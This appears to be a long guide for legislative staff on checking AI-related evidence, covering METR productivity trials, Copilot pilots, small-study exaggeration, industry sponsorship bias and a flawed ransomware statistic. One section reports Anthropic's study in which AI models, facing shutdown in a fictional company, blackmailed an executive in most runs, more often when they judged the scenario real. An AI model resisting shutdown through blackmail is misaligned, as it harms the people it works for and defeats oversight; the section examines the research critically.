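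A conclusion about "current" chatbots also goes out of date quickly. Peppin and colleagues were writing about models from 2023 and early 2024. Among later trials of novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference in laboratory work, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found substantial gains on computer-based tasks.

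The RAND and OpenAI studies had been public for about a year when Budd's office issued its release in February 2025, but the release mentions only the classroom exercise. Researchers make similar mistakes. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a later post proposing research on the subject, cites Soice and colleagues and OpenAI as evidence that AI help improves people's attempts to plan an attack "at least to some extent". The classroom exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show an improvement, and OpenAI's result was not statistically significant.

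### Asking the witness

Alstott said that existing AI could assist an attack. An aide who wanted the source would look first in his prepared statement, which the committee printed with the transcript, and then write to him. It would help to ask specifically which study shows this and what the people without AI achieved. RAND's own experiment does not prove him wrong, because a chatbot could be "capable of assisting" without being any better than a search engine. But the experiment does show why the aide should ask about the comparison.

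Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to another Senate subcommittee that November. In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2023), he described the evidence as preliminary and asked for more evaluation. One of his footnotes cites Anthropic's post and a Reuters report on the July hearing, which leads back to Amodei. He fairly used both sources to show that companies were looking into the risk. For the risk itself, he relied on early studies "that I've been briefed on", which he called "quite worrying" without naming the teams.

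Members of Congress can send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the answers go into the published record. They could have asked Inglesby which teams had briefed him and whether committee staff could read the studies in confidence. Amodei had offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. A staff member who attended could have asked how many people took part and what the testers compared the model with, and written down the answers without recording anything dangerous. If no answer comes, staff can accurately record that the witness has seen evidence the committee has not. A member can still give weight to the expert's judgment, but should not describe it to colleagues as a study.

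### The price of the EU's AI Act

Opponents of regulation produce chains like this too, and one of the best known is shorter. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Mueller estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

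Mueller took his cost data from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had carried out for the Commission. CEPS had estimated that the Act's requirements could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17%. No company had yet had to comply with the Act, so CEPS was modeling what compliance might cost.

In September 2021 three of the study's authors, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They pointed out that the requirements behind the 17% figure applied only to systems the Act classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to fall into this class. The 17% was also a maximum, for a company that was not already doing any of the required testing and record-keeping.

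Between the sentences, the population grew from high-risk systems to AI in general, and an upper limit became a forecast. Anyone can roughly correct for the change in population. If high-risk systems attract a share of spending similar to their share of systems, then 5% to 15% of €31 billion is about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. That range still assumes every company starts from nothing.

The corrected range is also uncertain. Mueller's estimate and the CEPS reply both depend on one model, so the reply corrects how he used it but adds no independent evidence. CEPS is the best authority on what its 17% meant, but the 5% to 15% was the Commission's forecast about its own draft law. If the true share turned out to be 30%, the upper end of the corrected range would double. Compliance costs also leave out projects that companies would abandon because of the Act, and harm that it would prevent.

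## Checking whether the study can support the claim

Once an aide has traced a claim to a study, the next step is to check whether the study's design could support what the witness says. They can do most of this by asking six questions that don't require statistical training. What did the researchers compare the AI with? What did they measure, and who did the measuring? Who took part? Which AI system did they use? When did they run the study? How precise is the estimate? The answers are usually in the methods section, and a missing answer is a reason for caution.

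METR's trial of coding tools, which Will Rinehart described to senators, is a good study to practise on. The researchers answered all six questions. They then ran the experiment again and warned people not to rely on the second set of results, but people misquoted both sets of results.

### How the early-2025 trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing on a project they already worked on, mostly bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers earned \$150 an hour.

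"With AI allowed" meant that developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. In the screen recordings the researchers checked, developers used no AI on about a sixth of the tasks that allowed it. On the tasks that did not allow AI, they could still use a search engine. The trial therefore measured the effect of permission to use AI, which is roughly what an employer gets by buying licences, rather than how well the AI would do the work alone.

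METR's trial measured how long developers took to finish a task, including changes made after another developer's review. Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, splitting one job into three with AI could not make them look more productive. Other field experiments reported increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code or bundles of proposed changes, but both counts can rise without more work getting done. The developers in METR's trial reported their own hours, but the researchers could check many tasks against recordings.

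Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists forecast a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts forecast a 38% cut.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers' own forecasts suggest that the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a standard method that uses only information from before the coin flip. Headline numbers often depend on adjustments like this, so an aide should find out what adjustment was made.

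### From sixteen developers to everyone else

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned against generalising and wrote that AI might well greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

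The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar among those who had.

The trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers. With that many tasks, the estimate is fairly informative about these 16. How well it applies to other developers depends on how typical these 16 were, and we can't learn that by giving the same people more tasks.

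The trial supports a claim like "In early 2025, AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well, probably by between 2% and 39%." Rinehart's conclusion about skilled workers in general goes well beyond that.

### The repeat lost the people it most needed

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment covering more than 800 tasks, with 10 developers from the original group and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

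METR published these figures with a warning that the data gave an unreliable signal. More developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably made people less willing to risk having to work without AI.

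Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 10% on five of them and 50% on the other five, so the average saving across all ten is 30%. If the developer submits only the first five to a trial, the researchers will find a 10% saving, even if they randomly assign those tasks correctly.

Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the long ones, the average time without AI was too short. Others started a second task while an AI agent worked on the first, so they could not say how much time they had spent on each.

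METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, and developers misjudged this in METR's own earlier trial. METR published its data, which allows a partial check of the assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem to be somewhat informative.

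TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the fastest in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. This figure shows how far selection could plausibly move the result, and TFD says it isn't a best guess. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. It gave no confidence intervals.

If familiarity with large, old projects caused the early-2025 slowdown, AI should help more on small, new ones. METR recruited the new developers partly from small, new projects, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, and the missing tasks could also explain it.

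### Four ways to misread minus 18%

METR's wording makes mistakes easy. It reported "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally is a slowdown. The minus sign belongs to the time, because the original paper defined the effect as:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

On this definition +19% means slower and −18% means faster.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, read the −18% as a slowdown. They wrote that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", and their table lists the −18% a few rows below a slowdown that they also write with a minus sign, as −19%. The same misreading may be why their abstract refers to "independent randomised trials" that measured a 19% slowdown, when only one trial did. They also gave the follow-up their top grade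 for reliability, with a note that it was hedged. It was a randomised trial, but the researchers who ran it had already explained why randomisation did not make its estimate reliable.

According to a blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), others treated the same figure as good news, claiming that new research showed an 18% productivity boost. That ignores METR's warning and gets the arithmetic wrong, since someone who needs 18% less time per task can do about 22% more tasks in an hour. Another article, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, reported that the follow-up "never happened", but 57 people took part in it.

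The fourth misreading is milder and comes from METR itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of its work from December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration". In the full post, METR had called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The summary explains in the next sentences that the method is now unreliable, but anyone who copies only the first sentence will leave out that caveat.

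### What METR measured next

Since developers would no longer give up AI, METR tried other methods, each of which measures a somewhat different thing. One METR researcher took 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with a coding agent and asked a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without the agent. METR (2026) reported time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the no-AI times are only the language model's estimates.

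Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. People use AI for jobs that were never worth doing by hand, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody needed, and these jobs inflate speed more than value. METR gives several reasons to doubt the numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect public work from two of seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more, and was confident that both had overstated the change in value.

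The newest experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot that two METR researchers published on 30 November 2026. They gave every participant eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Setting the task removes the problem of developers choosing what to submit. But the pilot used only one task, and both groups had AI, so the 1.8 measures the speedup from using one model instead of the other. A witness who told a committee that METR had found AI makes researchers 1.8 times as fast would wrongly imply a comparison with working without AI.

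METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the company's progress, not individuals' working speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the estimate as roughly twice the previous pace of improvement on well-defined tasks. Depending on the analysis, it could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace.

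| Figure a witness might quote from METR | Compared with | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer (early 2025) | The same developers with AI forbidden | Hours on tasks the developers chose in advance |
| 18% or 4% less time (late 2025) | The same, with many tasks and people missing | The same, but harder to record |
| 1.5 to 13 times (January 2026) | A language model's guess | Time on tasks done with a coding agent |
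| 3 times (spring 2026) | Respondents' own guess | Speed, by self-report |
| 1.8 times (November 2026) | People using an older AI model | Progress on one set task |
| About 2 times (November 2026) | Anthropic's own earlier pace | Improvement of its AI models |

All six numbers come from one careful organisation within about 18 months. The AI improved over that time, but much of the difference between the numbers comes from the choice of comparison. Presenting them as a trend from 19% slower to three times faster would mix several kinds of measurement.

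### Time saved, by the workers' own account

In the early-2025 trial, developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Many of the figures that reach governments are self-estimates of this kind.

At the end of 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for three months. In the Government Digital Service's report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government announced as nearly two weeks a year per person. That is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so a modest error in people's sense of time could create or hide a saving of this size.

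A saving of 26 minutes a day across 20,000 people could be presented as about 8,700 hours a day, the working time of more than 1,100 staff. That claim would hold only if people really saved the time and spent it on other useful work. Asking users how much time they saved can't establish either.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in the same months. Its evaluators asked staff about the tool and also watched some of them do set tasks with and without it. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and wrote emails slightly faster. They made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had recorded time savings for that kind of work in their diaries. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, but added that measuring productivity was not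 a key aim.

People can misquote that last finding as easily as the 26 minutes. "The evaluation did not find that Copilot raised productivity" is accurate, but "The evaluation found that Copilot did not raise productivity" is a stronger claim, and a pilot that wasn't designed to measure productivity can't support it. The more useful finding is that the results differed by task, which an average over a whole day's work will hide.

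Records that computers keep automatically have the same problem. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by as much as 180%. But they started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, and the extra apps did not bring a matching increase in downloads. Similarly, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output, partly because colleagues needed longer to review code that AI agents had helped write.

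These studies have far more data than METR's trial, but the tools were not randomly assigned. They also show that "AI raises productivity by X%" is incomplete unless the speaker says what people became more productive at. A witness can cite either 180% or 30% from the same study, and a committee concerned with economic growth should use the figure closest to what customers receive.

### "It can happen" and "it happens this often"

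Some experiments aren't meant to estimate an average. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 AI models from several developers in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model handles the company's email, which reveals that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Over 100 runs per model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did so 79% to 96% of the time.

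The researchers deliberately removed the model's other options, so that it had to either fail or do harm. They reported seeing no evidence of this behaviour in real use. They also developed the scenarios mainly by adjusting prompts to Claude models, so they were looking for a situation that would produce bad behaviour.

The 96% is therefore a share of repeated runs of one invented scenario. The usual formula gives 96 out of 100 a confidence interval of about 90% to 98%, which is far narrower than any in METR's trials. But that interval doesn't show how often AI systems blackmail people in offices, because repeating the scenario can't measure how often such a situation arises.

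Legislators have cited the experiment, and their wording matters. It is correct to say that "researchers built a scenario in which most leading models chose blackmail." "AI models resort to blackmail up to 96% of the time" is misleading because it omits that the percentage is of runs in that scenario. The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail also leaves out its denominator.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with 1970s studies that tried to teach apes human language (Summerfield and colleagues, *Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into what they saw. Summerfield and colleagues thought some AI researchers were repeating these mistakes, with too few control conditions, too little theory about what would count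 as scheming, and loaded words such as "scheming" itself.

The defence is that this kind of test is meant to show that a behaviour is possible, rather than to measure how often it occurs. One well-documented case is enough for that, and waiting for a reliable real-world rate would mean waiting for the harm to happen. Car makers similarly crash cars to find weak points before drivers do, without claiming that most journeys end in a crash. Anthropic also ran a comparison without the threat of shutdown or any conflict over goals, and the models almost never chose blackmail. This partly answers the complaint about controls by showing that the pressure in the scenario drove the behaviour.

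The experiment does not show whether its scenario resembles anything a working system will meet. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, against 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This difference does not establish that tests understate the danger, as some readers conclude, because those beliefs were not randomly assigned and the model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice. The experiment is a good reason to require testing, or to limit what an AI agent can do with a company's email without human approval, but it can't be used to estimate how many firms will have the problem.

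### Why small studies exaggerate

Of the six questions, people most often skip precision, because a statistically significant result seems to have passed that check. But in a small study, the estimated size of an effect can be less trustworthy when the result is significant.

Suppose an AI tool truly saves 10% of working time, and a study of it has a standard error of 10 percentage points, about the same as METR's early-2025 trial. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the study's estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 19.6 percentage points, from zero. Since the true saving is only 10%, the study can reach significance only if chance raises the estimate by almost another 10 points, which happens about 17% of the time. Most of the other 83% of such studies will be reported as finding no significant effect, even though the tool works.

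The studies that find a statistically significant saving all estimate it to be at least 19.6%, and their average estimate is about 25%, two and a half times the true saving. Even though nobody has cheated, anyone who hears only about the significant results will believe that the tool saves about a quarter of people's time.

| Size of study | Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Average saving among significant positive results |
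|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 points | 17% | 25% |
| 4 times as large | 5 points | 52% | 14% |
| 16 times as large | 2.5 points | 98% | 10% |

(The true saving is 10% in every row.)

In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this problem a type M error, with M for magnitude. It is worst when the true effect is small compared with the noise and when people publish or publicise only significant findings. An aide can get a rough sense of the risk from the confidence interval. If one end nearly touches zero, as in METR's interval of 2% to 39%, the central figure is more likely to be too large than too small. METR did publish its non-significant late-2025 results, which is some reassurance that it doesn't release only striking ones.

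The interval reflects chance in how tasks were randomly assigned, but gives little indication of what would happen with other developers, projects or tools. An independent reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, tried to allow for this by assuming that results would vary across trials of AI coding tools about as much as they do across trials of the same medical or economic intervention. Under one version of that assumption, the average effect across many such trials could lie anywhere from a 55% reduction in task time to a 193% increase. The estimated probability that AI slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumption.

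The huge range shouldn't be quoted as a finding about AI. One trial provides no information about how much trials differ, so nearly all of the range's width comes from the borrowed assumption. But using METR's usual interval to predict the next trial also requires an assumption, and the one it requires, that trials don't differ at all, is less believable.

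## Checking who ran the study and who paid

A study can have a fair comparison, a clear outcome and a narrow confidence interval, and its result can still depend on who chose the comparison or who decided to publish that study and not others. So an aide also needs to know who ran the study and who paid for it.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias how someone designs, analyses or presents a study. Plenty of people with conflicts do honest work. The ties to look for are funding (including free software and access to data), employment, seats on advisory boards, and equity, which means shares or options in a company that could gain from the result. A company may also control the research, either by holding the data, so that nobody can redo the analysis without its permission, or through a contractual right to block publication. *The Risks of Industry Influence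 in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish, which gives their employers both kinds of control.

Journals usually print a statement of competing interests with each article. Working papers often have none, so an aide may have to search authors' CVs and the company's website.

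### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the business school of MIT, and two at Safe Security, which sells AI software for managing cyber risk.

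The 80.83% is 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. The 2,272 includes every attack by eight criminal groups that the researchers had labelled as AI users. The eight totals in their table add up to that number, so an attack counted whether or not anyone had found AI in it. In the title, the researchers describe these attacks as "AI-Driven", although they had only labelled the groups as AI users.

The denominator, 2,811 attacks, is also odd. A second table later in the paper gives yearly attacks for ten groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, and the ten figures for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten, not a share of all ransomware attacks. Siegel and colleagues headed the second table "AI Associated", so by their own counting rule the share would be 100%. They also described the 2,811 attacks as covering 2023 and 2024,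 although the matching figures are for 2024 alone.

They supported the claim that each of the eight groups used AI with one footnote. For four of the groups, including the two largest, the footnote leads to an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reported that none of the CISA advisories mention AI. For Akira, the third largest, the source is a warning on a web page that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, the year after the one they counted. Only the source for FunkSec has a title that describes a group already using AI, and FunkSec made 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%.

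The figure spread that September after MIT Sloan published an article headed "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) credited the work to MIT Sloan. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, which made it seem proven that a fifth of attacks did not use AI.

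Security specialists objected at the end of October. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that REvil, one of its examples, used AI to set ransom demands. Gooding pointed out that police had dismantled Emotet, another example, years earlier. She contrasted the paper with reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the telecoms company Verizon, which describe criminals using AI to write phishing emails and clone voices but give no evidence that it drives ransomware on this scale. Gooding writes for Socket, which also sells security software, so she has a commercial interest too, but anyone can check whether the CISA advisories mention AI. Nobody had measured the true share of attacks that used AI, and the critics' experience is weaker evidence on that question because investigators may not be able to tell whether a person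 or AI wrote an email.

### Checking the alleged ties

By 31 October MIT had taken the paper down. It left a note that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare; he did not include the number in the title.

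Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* added that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, and that the company was funding the collaboration. A careful aide would repeat only part of this. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board*, an undated web page, lists Siegel as director of cybersecurity at MIT Sloan and Debayan Gupta as a cryptography professor, without mentioning MIT for Gupta. Siegel therefore held an advisory seat at some point, which the paper does not disclose. But the page does not fully support the claim that two MIT professors sat on "the board". A technical advisory board gives advice, while a board of directors governs a company, and the paper gives Siegel's title as principal research scientist.

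| Tie | What is public about the ransomware paper |
|---|---|
| Employment | Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, as the title page states |
| Equity | One of them, Vidit Baxi, co-founded the company, and founders normally hold shares |
| Advisory seat | Safe Security lists Siegel as an adviser; the paper does not mention it |
| Funding | Techzine reports that the company funds the work; neither the paper nor MIT's membership page settles it |
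| Control of data | The authors did not publish the list of attacks |
| Right to block publication | Not stated |

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us* says that member companies pay for most of the programme's research. Ordinary members give \$45,000 a year. Advisory members give \$120,000 a year for three years and can take part in research projects. The page does not name Safe Security, but the company's *About Us* dates its joint research with MIT to 2018, and a company announcement describes the algorithms in its product as "co-developed with MIT". Siegel and colleagues ended their paper by recommending, among other things, automated AI tools for quantifying risk. Safe Security sells such tools, and the footnote to that recommendation links to the company's blog.

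Corrections were as uneven as they had been for Toner-Rodgers's paper. MIT Sloan rewrote its article under a neutral title, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and explained in an editor's note that it had removed references to a working paper under revision. Readers could not tell from the note whether the 80% figure was wrong. TechRadar's first story stayed up with no link to its second, as Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* observed, though the same reporter wrote both. A week after the withdrawal, Expedient, another technology company, was still citing "a recent MIT Sloan analysis" in a marketing post, *The AI Paradox* (2025).

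### How a sponsor can change a result without lying

The ransomware figure fell apart on inspection. Sponsorship more often works through choices that each look reasonable.

A sponsor can influence a study's result by choosing what its product is compared with. A drug company can test a new pill against a placebo when doctors are choosing between the new pill and an older drug. An AI vendor can compare its assistant with no tool at all when the buyer already pays for a search engine and a cheaper chatbot. Both studies would be honest, but neither would show whether the new product is better than the existing alternatives.

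Researchers also choose how strict a threshold to use for statistical significance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta used a lenient 10% threshold, instead of the usual 5%, in internal research on whether its platform benefits well-being. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, the researchers used the 5% threshold and corrected for having tested many outcomes, as good practice recommends. People who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers reported the effect as not significant, though it would have passed the 10% threshold. Each standard is defensible alone, but using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms makes benefits easier to find.

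The choice of when to start measuring can have the same effect. Twitter's researchers studied whether notes written by users slow the spread of misleading posts, and measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Notes reduced sharing from then on, but most sharing happens before a note appears, so the effect on a post's total spread was much smaller.

The decision not to publish a study is the hardest one for outsiders to see. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, and think the bans were more likely the first measure to give a good result than the first the company tried. They can't prove this, because only Facebook knows what else it tried.

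The size of the distortion is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose an AI tool saves no time at all, and a company tests it in ten separate pilots, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It publishes the best one. On average, that pilot will show a saving of about 15%. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives a general formula for the expected best of N trials:

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

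Here μ is the true effect and σ the standard error. The approximation is good only for large N, and for ten trials it gives 21 points where the exact answer is 15. Nobody has falsified anything in either case. A reader who knew about all ten pilots would discount the result, but vendors tend to leave the number of pilots out of their reports.

Companies can also influence research without interfering in it or changing any scientist's opinion. If scientists in a field hold different views and a company funds the ones whose approach already suits it, those scientists publish more, win promotion and train students. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

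### How often the sponsor's product wins

Medical researchers have measured the combined effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others (95% interval) | Cochrane's rating of the evidence |
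|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 times (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |

If 60 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones did. The interval for harms is too wide for the reviewers to tell whether there was any difference. They also found that sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often (0.83 times as often, interval 0.70 to 0.98), which is a good reason to read the results section before the conclusion.

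Lundh and colleagues looked for differences in quality that might explain the gap and mostly found none. Sponsored studies handled randomisation and dropouts about as well as the others, and were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). So the standard checks on design miss part of what causes the gap. Some of it may not come from bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products that did well in earlier tests. The ratio measures only how much the two groups of studies differ, so it can't separate that explanation from a biased choice of comparator.

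Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol drugs, found larger effects in the studies without company money. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animal experiments. Still, 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance.

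A study's company funding can also be partial or total. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. When companies were the only funders, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when there were other funders. Five of the 409 trials made their data freely available.

### What is known about AI research

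There is no Cochrane-style estimate for AI, and researchers have mostly counted ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. They found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. They treat any such author as a conflict of interest, which is a broad definition, since a company engineer may have no product at stake in a given paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that company-funded AI papers attract more citations and draw on a narrower and more recent set of earlier work.

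The most detailed count concerns social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for any author who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have learned of it from the paper itself in only 20%. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

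This definition of a tie is also wide. An academic who published a paper with a Google employee three years earlier counts as tied, even if the new paper is about Twitter. But the researchers probably missed many ties. When they compared public data with the CVs of academics who had edited these papers, the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. The researchers also did not test whether tied papers reach results more favorable to companies.

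They also found that papers with industry ties received about twice the attention of the rest, including more mentions in policy documents. These ties were concentrated in research on why people share false news, with few in research on how the platforms work. A committee could therefore receive only sound studies and still hear mostly about users' behaviour.

Companies that sell evaluations of AI models have a version of the same problem. In an experiment in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude each judged answers from two models, one trained on GPT-4o's data and the other on Claude's. GPT-4o was almost evenly split over 803 comparisons, while Claude preferred the model trained on its own data 61% of the time. Each judge therefore favored the model trained on its own data more than the other judge did, but without a neutral third judge, the experiment can't show how much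 of the difference comes from each judge's bias. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a simulation of evaluators that depend on fees from the companies they grade, but its results were only suggestive.

### Three companies that tested their own products

Hospitals and regulators sometimes have to act on a company's own evidence. The outcome depends a good deal on whether anyone else can check that evidence.

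Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to much of the American hospital system, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that, given a random patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model rated the first as the higher risk 76% to 83% of the time. A coin toss would score 50%. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model scored 63%. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

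Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 it released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. A second Michigan team later found that the timing of the predictions explained much of the model's apparent skill. The model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, and 62% when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions, so its score partly reflected what doctors were already doing. Epic's figures need not have been false, but nobody outside the company could find this problem until a hospital with the right data and staff took the time to look.

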